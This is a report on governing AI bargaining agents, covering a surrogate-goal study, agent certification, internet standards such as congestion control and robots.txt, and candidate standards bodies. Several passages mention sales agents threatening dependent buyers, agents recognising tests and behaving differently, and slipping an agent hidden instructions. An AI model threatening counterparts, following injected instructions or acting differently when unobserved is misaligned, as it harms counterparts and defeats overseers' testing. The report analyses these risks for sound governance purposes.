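*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, from April 2026, illustrates what testing a more complicated commitment involves. The experiment tried to make language models respond to a harmless substitute threat exactly as they would have responded to the original. In one of its 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company originally threatens to spend money spreading rumors about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount instead.

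The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples so that it would answer threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure asked a model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the original threat, and then answer the rewritten version. Each step used a fresh context.
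- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three-step procedure keeps the contexts separate so that the model that answers receives only what looks like an ordinary threat. If its context showed that the threat was harmless, the model might be less likely to give in.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often the model gave in. They compared its responses to surrogate threats with its earlier responses to the original threats. They also checked for side effects in 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat.

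| Method | Match with responses to the original threat | Change in behavior when money might burn without a threat | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 without written reasoning | Large drops for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

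The three-step procedure performs best overall, although GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting and produced usable answers in only 55 scenarios. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably.

The researchers had to rewrite the basic prompt to get a meaningful test. Under the original prompt, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching the two responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The results therefore describe agents that the researchers had already adjusted to make the test possible.

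A real threatener may also need the agent's rates of giving in to the two threats to match much more closely than an experiment can confirm. In the pump purchase, carrying out the spare-parts threat costs the supplier $10,000, and melting down its castings costs $9,900. If giving in is worth $20,000 to the supplier and the purchasing agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time, the castings threat is worth $8,040 to the supplier on average and the spare-parts threat $8,000. Each percentage point by which the agent gives in less often to the castings threat costs the supplier $299 on average, so a gap of 0.14 points would be enough to make it threaten the spare parts again.

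With 20 samples of each response, a tester couldn't reliably distinguish a 50% rate from a 60% one. That would take about 400 samples of each, and detecting a gap of 0.14 percentage points would take millions. The manufacturer could instead choose castings that are cheaper for the supplier to destroy, at the risk of attracting more threats. The researchers also mention making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. Either change would leave more room for error.

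### Evidence beyond testing

A certifier doesn't have to rely on tests alone.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | A breach, or an upper limit on the rate of breaches in situations like those tested | Other situations, and conduct when the agent doesn't suspect a test |
| Inspection of code and instructions | What the ordinary code always does, and what the principal told the agent to do | What the model does with its instructions |
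| Hardware attestation | Which program is running | Whether that program behaves well |
| Transaction logs | What the agents wrote and, with delivery records, whether the companies kept their promises | What the agents would have done in other circumstances |
| Deposits | That a proven breach will cost the company money | Whether the company will still find a breach worthwhile |

Inspection works best on the ordinary code around a language model. An inspector who reads the sales agent's prompt might find an instruction to threaten buyers that have no other source of parts. Without such an instruction, the model could still produce the threat, and nobody can yet predict its conduct by reading its numerical weights. But if a short program blocks everything the agent sends except a price, a quantity and a date, the inspector can prove that the agent won't make the threat through that channel.

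Albayaydh and Zhao built a more flexible version of this, a program that checks each message an agent sends against the rules of a negotiation before it reaches the counterpart. The program made outcomes less variable for both models they tested. A supplier could enforce the expiry rule similarly, with stock software that blocks the release of the 1,000 housings to anyone else until Friday. The certifier would then need to check only the stock software, however unpredictable the model was. No simple program can recognize every bluff or veiled threat, though, so this approach suits promises about goods and money better than a general duty of good faith.

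Hardware attestation can link a test or inspection to the agent that buyers meet. Some processors can load a program into a protected area, compute a short fingerprint of it, and sign the fingerprint with a key that the chipmaker installed. The manufacturer can compare the signed fingerprint with the one on the certificate. As long as the fingerprint covers the model's weights, prompt and filters, changing even one word makes the two differ. The manufacturer still has to trust the chip, and researchers have broken such protections. Attestation also covers only the agent, so the supplier could have an employee make the threat by telephone.

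Attestation would also make conditional commitments easier to arrange. Duclaux and colleagues showed that hidden changes to a program make transparency useless, and a fingerprint reveals those changes. An inspector that both companies trust could read the two programs in private, and each agent could then check the other's fingerprint before committing. But this arrangement would share the weakness of the simplest cooperative program, because cooperation would stop whenever either company installed an update that the inspector hadn't approved.

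Logs record real deals, so they avoid the problem of agents recognizing that they are being tested. If both agents sign every message, neither company can later alter what the other wrote. A supplier with 100,000 clean negotiations on record could claim a threat rate below 3 in 100,000, and few testers could run enough trials to match that. The claim assumes the record is complete and reviewers spot every threat. If they spot only 70%, the upper bound rises to about 4.3 in 100,000.

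A deposit gives the supplier a reason to comply, whatever its agent is like. Suppose a threat would earn the supplier $20,000, and an arbiter recognizes 70% of real threats but wrongly finds a threat in 5% of honest negotiations. Making a threat raises the chance of losing the deposit by 65 percentage points, so the deposit must be at least $20,000/0.65, or about $30,800, to deter it. An honest supplier would lose an average of about $1,540 per order to the arbiter's mistakes, out of the $12,000 it would gain at a price of $94.

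Clearer rules make deposits much cheaper. If they helped the arbiter recognize 95% of threats and it mistook only 1% of honest negotiations for threats, a deposit of about $21,300 would be enough, and mistakes would cost an honest supplier about $210 an order on average. The forfeited money probably shouldn't go to the manufacturer, because the purchasing agent would then have a reason to provoke a threat, or to demand a discount in return for not reporting one.

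### What today's certificates attest

Companies that sell or use AI agents can already be certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review a company's controls once a year and test the agent at least once a quarter.

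Sensiba, an audit firm, describes testing an agent's general reliability and whether it invents facts, follows malicious instructions hidden in its input, uses tools unsafely or leaks data. Sensiba then reports to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* likewise describes adversarial testing combined with a structured audit. Certified companies can add a trustmark to their entry in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

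ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organization manages AI. An organization that follows it has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems. An auditor looks for evidence that these processes exist and work. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for any particular agent.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
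|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI agent and the company's controls around it | The company's system for managing AI |
| Main evidence | Technical tests and an audit of controls | An audit of policies, assessments, records and practice |
| What the certificate attests | The agent and controls met the requirements when assessed | The management system met the requirements within the stated scope |
| What it means for bargaining | The agent passed tests for faults such as leaks and hidden instructions, which can affect a negotiation | The company has a process that could include rules on bargaining, if it chose to write any |

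If the supplier has both, the AIUC-1 certificate is good evidence that someone other than the supplier has tried to make the sales agent malfunction. Much of that testing protects the supplier, for example by making it harder for the manufacturer to slip the agent an instruction to accept $82. A sales agent that never leaks data or invents facts could pass every kind of test that Sensiba lists and still threaten every buyer that depends on the supplier.

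The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is less direct evidence of an agent's conduct because it covers the company's management system, but it helps when the agent changes. A company whose system works is more likely to know which model and prompt it is running, and to review an update before it reaches customers. However, two suppliers could both qualify even if one prohibits threats over spare parts and the other accepts them as a commercial risk.

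A certifier that wanted to cover bargaining could truthfully state that a named model, with a named prompt and set of tools, made no spare-parts threats in 3,000 negotiations drawn from a described set of situations, against a listed panel of counterparts. The certificate could include the agent's fingerprint so that buyers could tell whether they were dealing with the same agent. This claim would be much narrower than "this agent bargains fairly", but the manufacturer could check it and work out roughly what it was worth.

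## Internet standards that ask for restraint

Most computers send data more slowly when the internet is crowded, although nobody certifies that they will. The rule comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that also writes many of the internet's message formats and publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs. The IETF can't punish a sender that ignores the rule, and such a sender can sometimes finish its transfer sooner. The rule has lasted anyway, which suggests that a body that writes message formats can also govern conduct.

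### Why senders slow down

Data crosses the internet in packets. A router that receives packets faster than it can pass them on holds them in a queue, and it drops new arrivals once the queue is full. TCP, the protocol that carried most downloads for much of the internet's history, detects missing packets and resends them.

*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) describes how TCP connections in the mid-1980s resent packets that were still in transit or had already arrived. The extra copies crowded the network further, until adding traffic reduced the amount of useful data that got through. Engineers call this congestion collapse. Van Jacobson began work on a remedy in 1986, and the IETF now requires it in TCP software.

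Congestion control limits how many packets a sender may have in transit at once. Under a rule called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the sender may raise the limit by at most one packet after each round trip without a loss, and it cuts the limit in half when it detects a loss.

Suppose sender A has 30 packets in transit, sender B has 10, and the path they share overflows at 40. Both lose a packet and halve their limits, to 15 and 5. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so after ten round trips they are at 25 and 15 and the path overflows again. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 packets to 10, and after another cycle it will be 5. Adding leaves the gap unchanged and halving cuts it in half, so the two approach equal shares although neither knows that the other exists. (This assumes that their round trips take equally long and that both notice every overflow.)

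This rule is a behavioral commitment, because a sender that never slows down can still send valid packets. The IETF wrote it deliberately. Floyd states that standardizing a protocol like TCP covers both the information that computers exchange and any mechanism critical to performance, such as cutting the limit after a loss.

Floyd feared that a vendor would advertise a "faster TCP" that backed off less, that rivals would respond with more aggressive versions, and that the internet would end up permanently congested. A browser can get a similar advantage without changing TCP by opening ten connections to the same site, which gives it roughly ten shares of the bandwidth. Under the web standard of the time, browsers were not supposed to keep more than two connections open to any server. Anyone who writes a rule about fair shares has to decide what counts as one participant, and the same question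 would arise with a company that can run 50 purchasing agents.

One of Floyd's simulations shows how much damage a single sender can do by never slowing down. The sender shared a link with three TCP connections. Its packets then had to cross a second link with about 9% of the first one's capacity, so most of them got no further. When it sent very little, the shared link delivered useful data at 99% of its capacity. When it sent at 131.5% of that capacity, useful delivery fell to 10.7%. The sender gained nothing by raising its rate from 10.5% to 131.5% of capacity, since it received 8.4% at both rates.

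The sender that did not slow down would have gained a lot if the second link had been fast. Floyd and Fall (1998) also simulated that case in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, and the sender left the TCP connections almost no bandwidth.

### A formula for an acceptable rate

The halving rule implies a speed limit that an outsider can calculate. Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997), in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, derived it by assuming that losses arrive at regular intervals:

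1. The number of packets in transit climbs from *W*/2 to *W*, one per round trip, and then drops back. Each cycle therefore lasts *W*/2 round trips.
2. The average number in transit is 3*W*/4, so the sender delivers 3*W*/4 × *W*/2 = 3*W*²/8 packets per cycle.
3. There is one loss per cycle. If a fraction *p* of packets gets lost, a cycle contains 1/*p* packets, so *W* = √(8/(3*p*)).
4. Dividing the data sent in a cycle by the time it takes gives

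rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √*p*)

The constant is √(3/2), or about 1.22, and falls to 0.87 if the receiver acknowledges only every second packet. The formula holds for long transfers with light or moderate losses, and it leaves out the time TCP spends waiting after several losses at once.

With 1,500-byte packets, a round-trip time of 0.1 seconds and 1% loss, the limit is about 183,000 bytes (1.5 megabits) a second. At 4% loss, it is half that. A sender with half the round-trip time is allowed to send twice as fast, so two senders can both obey the rule and still get unequal shares of the same link.

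Floyd and Fall wanted routers to use a formula of this kind to catch senders that cheat. A router can measure a sender's traffic and its own loss rate, but it doesn't have the sender's round-trip time, so it would have to use the shortest plausible one, which lets some aggressive senders through. Their second test doesn't need the round-trip time. If the loss rate more than quadruples, a compliant sender should cut its sending rate by about half, so a router could restrict any heavy sender whose rate hasn't fallen below 90% of what it was. Unlike FIPA's sincerity rule, neither test requires the sender's code or a theory of what the sender intends.

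Floyd and Fall thought such tests were necessary because users had no concrete incentive to hold back and sometimes got more bandwidth if they didn't. Software vendors did face social pressure, since being blamed for degrading the internet would be bad for business, but Floyd and Fall didn't think that was enough. Other users couldn't punish a cheat either. A TCP sender doesn't know whom it is competing with, so it can't stop cooperating with whoever cheated, as the detection threshold for regular trading partners assumes a victim can. Floyd and Fall concluded that the incentive had to come from the network.

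A router could also make restraint less important by giving each connection its own queue and serving the queues in turn. In a simulation with three TCP connections and one sender that did not slow down for congestion, this held that sender to about 25% of the link. With three such senders and one TCP connection, the slow second link still dropped most of the traffic. Useful delivery fell to 35% of normal, compared with 10% when all traffic shared one queue. Separate queues, an interaction rule, helped a good deal here but did not fully replace the rule of conduct that senders should slow down.

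### How the IETF judges a new algorithm

Halving the sending rate after a packet loss works poorly on some modern networks, so companies keep inventing alternatives. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (RFC 9743, March 2025) sets out how the IETF should assess them.

Assessors must test a proposed algorithm alongside the existing standard algorithms on a shared link. They look at whether it does more *harm* to other traffic than those algorithms do, where harm includes lost speed, added delay and lost packets. They must check whether it can completely starve other connections, and should also explore what happens when some participants don't comply. An algorithm meant for general use but without evidence from internet-scale deployment can only become an "Experimental" document, and software shouldn't ship with an experimental algorithm as its default. Every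 specification must state in its abstract whether the IETF agrees that the algorithm is safe to use on the internet.

The document sets almost no numerical thresholds. It sets no limit on how much speed an older connection may lose, and it explicitly doesn't require a new algorithm to share equally with the old ones. The IETF community weighs the evidence case by case. A committee drafting rules for bargaining agents might find this encouraging, because a respected technical body is regulating conduct by judgment and requiring certain kinds of evidence to support it.

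Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge the limits of this process, writing that deployment "is not, in fact, gated" by publication. CUBIC, now the most common algorithm, appeared in a research paper in 2008 and became the default in Linux. The IETF published a description of it in 2017 and made it a proposed standard only in 2023. Google's BBR reached Linux in 2016, and YouTube used it for years while the IETF was still discussing it.

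### What outsiders measured in BBR

BBR estimates the available bandwidth and the round-trip time instead of waiting for packet losses. It regularly tries sending at 125% of its current rate to check for spare capacity. On a full link, this causes losses for everyone. The older algorithms respond by slowing down, while the first version of BBR kept the bandwidth it had gained.

*Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) found that a single BBR connection could take up about 40% of a link's capacity when competing with as many as 16 connections using CUBIC or its predecessor, Reno. An equal share among 17 connections would be just under 6%.

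They traced this to a safety feature that limits BBR's packets in transit to twice its estimated bandwidth multiplied by its estimated round-trip time. Suppose the router's queue is long and full, and the older connections' packets make up a fraction *p* of it. BBR then gets a fraction 1 − *p* of the bandwidth. When it pauses to measure the round-trip time, the other connections' packets are still in the queue, so its estimate is proportional to *p*. The cap is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the queue. BBR displaces the other connections' packets until its own, a fraction 1 − *p* of the queue, reach the cap, which happens at *p* = 1/2. BBR then has half the bandwidth, but the pauses bring its average share down to about 40%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of competing connections, so BBR gets the same share against 16 as against one.

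Nothing suggests that Google intended the unfairness. It came from the interaction of two estimates and a cap that Google had presented as a safeguard. Outsiders could discover it because anyone could run BBR in a laboratory.

Google revised BBR twice. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments and compared the three versions in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*. With short router queues, the first version took more than an equal share of bandwidth, the second took less and the third came close. With long queues, CUBIC took more bandwidth than any of the three. An earlier study had found that the third version dominated CUBIC with short queues, and Sarpkaya and colleagues suspect that the longer round-trip times in that study explain the difference. The result of even a careful fairness test therefore depends heavily on the network the tester chooses.

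Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*. They first replaced the usual fairness index, which gave the same score of 0.8 to a contest that CUBIC dominated and one that BBR dominated. Their alternative, relative harm, is the fraction of its speed that an existing connection loses to newcomers, minus the fraction it would lose under equal sharing. If a lone connection loses 70% of its speed to a single newcomer, the relative harm is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

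They then wrote a program that looks for the worst cases. It runs a batch of experiments with different link speeds, delays, queue lengths and numbers of connections, keeps the settings that produce the most harm, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. With 300 experiments, it found cases nearly as bad as those found in a sweep of 3,500. Testers of negotiating agents could use the same method, since random trials could easily miss a rare situation in which a sales agent makes threats.

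In one setting, where five CUBIC connections competed with one BBR connection, the harm fell from 0.68 under BBR's first version to 0.09 under its third. On fast links with long delays, the harm hardly changed. CUBIC also took about as long as before to recover after a burst of short BBR transfers.

Public criticism therefore seems to have partly changed Google's behavior. Ware and Zhang's team attribute the second and third versions to the unfairness and other faults that researchers kept finding. The IETF also has some leverage, because it wants BBR to coexist better with CUBIC before standardizing it. An IETF working group adopted BBR in October 2024 and intends to publish it as an experimental document (Swett, 2026, *BBR Congestion Control Draft*). Fora Soft (2026), a video software company, reports that BBR still had no RFC in October 2026. By then, all of Google's sites had been using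 the third version for at least a year.

### Why most senders comply anyway

The IETF doesn't enforce any of this. The charter reproduced in its *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg) Internet Drafts* doesn't cover assessing whether a particular implementation complies with the standards. No certificate of compliance exists, and preventing another congestion collapse doesn't seem to have required a large-scale version of Floyd and Fall's router tests.

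Defaults probably explain most of it. Someone who writes an app opens a connection and leaves the speed to the operating system. CUBIC is the default on Linux, Windows and macOS, according to Fora Soft, so three sets of developers decide how most computers behave. Switching to BBR on Linux takes only two lines in a configuration file, but few people do it, because they don't know the choice exists or have little to gain from it.

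The sender's algorithm controls the speed, so the companies that send the most data have the most influence over how bandwidth is shared. Sarpkaya and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a 2019 survey, that BBR carries about 40% of internet traffic by volume. A few well-known companies can respond to social pressure more easily than millions of anonymous users can. But one such company can also change how a large part of the internet shares bandwidth without asking anyone.

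Restraint can also benefit the sender, because a sender that overloads its own path may lose and delay its own packets, as Floyd notes. Routers increasingly limit the damage from senders that don't show restraint. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) found that BBR and CUBIC shared a Wi-Fi link more fairly when the router actively managed its queues, especially with a method that separates connections.

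### Robots.txt and AI preferences

Robots.txt lets a website's owner make requests of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, whereas congestion control specifies what a sender should do. Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, and the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

A website's operator puts a text file at a fixed address, and can use the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /prices/` to ask OpenAI's crawler to stay out of the price pages. Under RFC 9309, if two rules apply to the same page, the more specific one wins. If the server fails when a crawler requests the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. RFC 9309 also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization, so a site that needs to keep crawlers out must use a password or block them.

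For many years search companies had good reason to comply, because website owners wanted visitors and search companies wanted the owners to cooperate. Companies that run AI crawlers have weaker reasons. A company that collects pages to train a model may send the website no visitors, and it gets less data if it skips the pages.

A website's operator can check whether crawlers comply by reading the site's logs, provided that the crawlers identify themselves truthfully. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites with no links to them, barred all bots from them, and then asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered in detail. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account. Cloudflare's method resembles the best test for a sales agent, which is to approach it as an ordinary customer.

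Robots.txt also can't express some preferences that site owners now have. A newspaper may want search engines to index its articles but not want anyone to train a model on them. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences to address this. One of its drafts defines a vocabulary of uses, and the other lets a site attach a preference such as `train-ai=n` to a page or to its robots.txt file. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement.

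The group missed its August 2025 target. At the end of that year its members were still arguing about the categories, especially where search stops and AI begins when a search engine answers questions with a language model. Writing `train-ai=n` in a header is easy to standardize, but deciding what it covers affects who gets to use whose work, so publishers and AI companies have reason to fight over it, as buyers and sellers would over the baseline for a threat.

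Other organizations can still turn such a standard into a commitment without the IETF changing its text. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser signals provide something close to a natural experiment on what happens when a stated wish gains legal force. Each is one short line that the browser adds to its requests to ask websites to respect the user's privacy.

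| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | `DNT: 1` | `Sec-GPC: 1` |
| Start | Proposed in 2009, in browsers from 2011 | October 2020 |
| Request | Don't track me across websites | Don't sell or share my personal data |
| Duty under California law | Websites must disclose how they respond to it (since 2014) | Businesses that the law covers must treat it as a valid opt-out |
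| Outcome | Most websites ignored it, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025 | Regulators have penalized companies that ignored it |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's formats, set up a working group on Do Not Track in 2011. The group had little trouble with the header but spent years on what "tracking" meant and what a website had to stop doing when it received the signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect less data, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it and stop only some uses. The main advertising alliance left in 2013, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019, citing a lack of adoption.

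A dispute about defaults further weakened Do Not Track. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's choice, and one of the specification's editors changed the Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser. Defaults had spread restraint in congestion control, where whoever set the default controlled how the sender behaved. Microsoft controlled only the request not to track, and sending it by default gave recipients an excuse to ignore it.

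Global Privacy Control started from California's privacy act, which already gave residents the right to stop businesses from selling their data. Rules that took effect in August 2020 required businesses to honor such requests when a browser sent them automatically, so the signal's designers didn't have to persuade advertisers to agree on a definition.

California's attorney general then checked whether online retailers were complying. An investigator can switch on the opt-out signal, visit a shop and see whether the browser still sends data to advertising companies. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, and in September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. All three cases involved other violations besides the failure to honor the signal, so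 the amounts don't show the penalty for that failure alone. From January 2027 another California law will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

The different outcomes of Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are hard to explain without the change in the law. California required websites only to say what they did about Do Not Track, and many could comply by saying that they did nothing. But the law wasn't the only difference. Global Privacy Control is a narrower request, since a website may still collect data for its own use. It also came after several years of privacy scandals, when large companies had already built systems to handle opt-outs. Penalties against a few companies also don't show how many others comply with it.

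If a supplier added a "no threats" extension to A2A, it would start out much like Do Not Track, as a header with no agreement on what recipients must do.

### Where the comparison with bargaining agents breaks

TCP's congestion rule responds to lost packets, which a sender can count, but a rule about threats or retaliation has to respond to events that the two sides may describe differently. TCP software also applies its rule the same way each time, while a language-model agent might follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next. A laboratory result for one agent is therefore less likely to hold outside the laboratory.

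Defaults would help with agents, but probably less than they help with TCP. A few AI companies supply most of the models, as a few teams supply the operating systems, and those companies could train their models not to make threats. But a supplier that could earn another $20,000 on one order has a strong reason to change its agent's prompt, while hardly anyone changes a computer's congestion algorithm to save a fraction of a second.

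Two agents that deal directly also have no router between them. Floyd and Fall could place their tests where all the traffic had to pass, and California's investigators could watch what a browser sent. But the manufacturer sees only its own negotiations with the supplier and can't tell whether other buyers got the same threat.

Bargaining agents are easier to govern in one respect than TCP senders or web crawlers. A manufacturer usually knows which company it bought from, so it can refuse to buy there again, tell other buyers or sue. A TCP sender can't find out who took its bandwidth, and a website may not know who runs a disguised crawler.

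## Which authority each kind of rule needs

Global Privacy Control relies on several bodies: its designers wrote the signal, California made it binding, and the state's attorney general pursues companies that ignore it. Authority over a rule for agents can be split in the same way, into six powers:

- *Choosing* among acceptable rules, such as two message formats or several ways to divide a gain
- *Writing* the chosen rule precisely enough for others to apply
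- *Testing* whether an agent follows it
- *Certifying* the result for people who can't run the test themselves
- *Watching* what the agent does in real dealings
- *Punishing* a breach by taking something away from the company responsible

No single body has to hold all six, but a rule won't work if it needs a power that nobody holds. Different kinds of rule need different powers:

| Power | Message format | Interaction rule, such as an auction | Self-enforcing conduct, such as an even split at a public price | Conduct that invites cheating, such as making no spare-parts threats |
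|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Needed if companies favor different formats | Needed | Needed, and the choice moves money | Needed, and the choice moves money |
| Writing | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Testing | Any counterpart can do it | Needed for the platform more than for the agents | Hardly needed | Needed, though tests prove only so much |
| Certifying | Optional | Useful for the operator | Not needed | Needed when counterparts can't test |
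| Watching | Most errors reveal themselves | Needed, to catch collusion and a dishonest operator | The counterpart can do it | Needed |
| Punishing | Not needed | Needed, to hold bidders and the operator to the result | Not needed | Needed, unless regular partners can punish each other |

An auction needs most of these powers, but many of them apply to one operator instead of thousands of agents, so supervising it takes much less work.

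Choosing an even split at a public price is the hard part, because whoever picks the rule decides who gets the money. The same is true of the baseline for a threat, which was worth $20,000 on the pump order. Knowing how to write protocols doesn't qualify anyone to make these choices. Buyers and sellers would both want a vote, or at least a way to refuse the result.

### What existing bodies can do

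The Agentic AI Foundation is the obvious candidate to write rules for agents, because it already hosts A2A and MCP. The Linux Foundation formed it in December 2025 around projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By October 22, 2026, it had 305 members, including Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, all of which are formats, protocols or software.

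The foundation also has seven working groups. The one on agentic commerce, with a chair from Shopify and a co-chair from OpenAI, covers "discovery, negotiation, payment authorization", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*. Its remit therefore includes negotiation, but it's unclear from the description whether that means a standard field for counteroffers or a duty to honor them. None of the seven descriptions mentions threats or reciprocity. Other groups work on things a conduct standard would need, such as portable identity, audit trails and ways to recover from failures.

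The Agentic AI Foundation can choose and write rules, and its projects can publish tests. According to the foundation, its technical committee has one representative from each of eight Platinum members, sets the requirements for new projects, and reviews proposals. The foundation has little power to punish anyone, because a company can use A2A without joining.

NIST can't compel anyone either. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, has three pillars. The first is industry-led standards, where NIST looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. The second is community-led protocols, where NIST looks for barriers to shared protocols and the National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software. The third is research, where NIST studies agent identity and develops security tests, partly so that consumers can compare products.

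The initiative began with a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on identity and authorization. Two NIST staff members, Fisher (*Back to the Future*, 2026) and Booth, have since published posts on agent identity. In July, NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade AI models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). This work gives NIST experience of testing, but so far it has covered only performance, security and identity.

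The federal document *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) comes closer to addressing conduct. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If a supplier ordered its sales agent to threaten to cut off a manufacturer's spare parts, the threat would not meet that definition. The practices mainly help operators control their own agents, but the manufacturer also needs protection from the supplier that operates the agent.

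NIST's voluntary documents can still become requirements in practice. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that they often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require. If NIST wrote a guideline on bargaining, a government department could require anyone selling to its purchasing agent to follow the guideline.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is working on how users delegate authority to agents and how agents make payments. The payments work starts from Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, according to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. These specifications would help the supplier confirm that the purchasing agent may spend the manufacturer's money, but they don't address how hard either agent may bargain.

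The IETF and the W3C have the same two powers as the foundation, to choose standards and to write them. Both have used these powers to address conduct, the IETF in congestion control and the W3C in Do Not Track, but neither can cut a company off from the internet.

ISO and IEC also write standards but leave certification to others. According to CEPA, their 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Accredited certifiers can test or audit a company, keep checking it and withdraw its certificate. IEEE, the engineers' association, has a standard for ethical system design, IEEE 7000-2021. Bradley's *Global AI Governance* (2025) lists it among five key frameworks. A developer could use it to consider whether a sales agent should pressure dependent buyers, but the answer would have to come from a rule for bargaining.

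Tests for commercial agents are developing separately. MLCommons (2025) reports that 34 organizations met in 2025 to discuss which evaluations a company would need before launching an agent that can place an order or issue a refund. The meeting was about reliability, which matters first to the agent's own principal.

Marketplace operators come closest to holding all six powers. An operator can write rules into its terms of access, test agents before admitting them, read the messages on its platform, and exclude a supplier or keep its deposit. But an operator that earns a commission on each sale may tolerate a threat that closes a deal, at least until buyers start leaving.

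Regulators and courts can impose the strongest penalties. They already deal with threats and lies between businesses under the law on extortion, duress and misrepresentation, and a company can't escape those rules by using software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong advice about refunds and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone brings a case.

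### Certifying procedures instead of results

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures, which seems odd if the concern is what the company's agent does to others. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) helps explain why certifiers do this. It distinguishes rules by the stage at which they intervene. A technology rule specifies the equipment or steps a firm must use. A performance rule sets the result and leaves the method to the firm. A management rule requires the firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

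For the sales agent, the rules might read:

- Technology: *The agent shall send its offers through a filter that passes only a price, a quantity and a date.*
- Performance: *The agent shall make spare-parts threats in fewer than one negotiation in 1,000.*
- Management: *The supplier shall identify when its agent might threaten a buyer, put controls in place, and review them after every update.*

Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules work well when results are easy to measure, and that technology rules work well when firms are similar and their methods change slowly. When neither is the case, management rules have an advantage because firms know their own operations better than a regulator does.

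Bargaining agents mostly fall into this last category. The filter would suit a standard order but not one where the agents have to discuss a drawing. Measuring the threat rate takes thousands of trials for each version, and the agent may recognize them as a test. Regulators seem to take a similar view of AI in general, since *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes nearly all Western AI regulation so far as management-based. Coglianese and Crum argue for this approach in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) because they consider fixed guardrails unrealistic for AI.

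Food inspection shows how checks can fail. US inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which don't reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. In 1996 the government began requiring meat plants to identify the points where they could control contamination, set a limit for each, keep records and correct any failures. Fish processors have to do the same.

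Inspectors struggled to judge the plans. They visited fish processors once a year and usually examined one high-risk product line. On about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years into the program, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. Meat plants always had an inspector on site, but many inspectors lacked the expertise to evaluate a plan. Officials in the two largest offices thought reviewing every plan could take up to five more years. In five years, a supplier that updates its AI agent four times a year would release 20 new versions.

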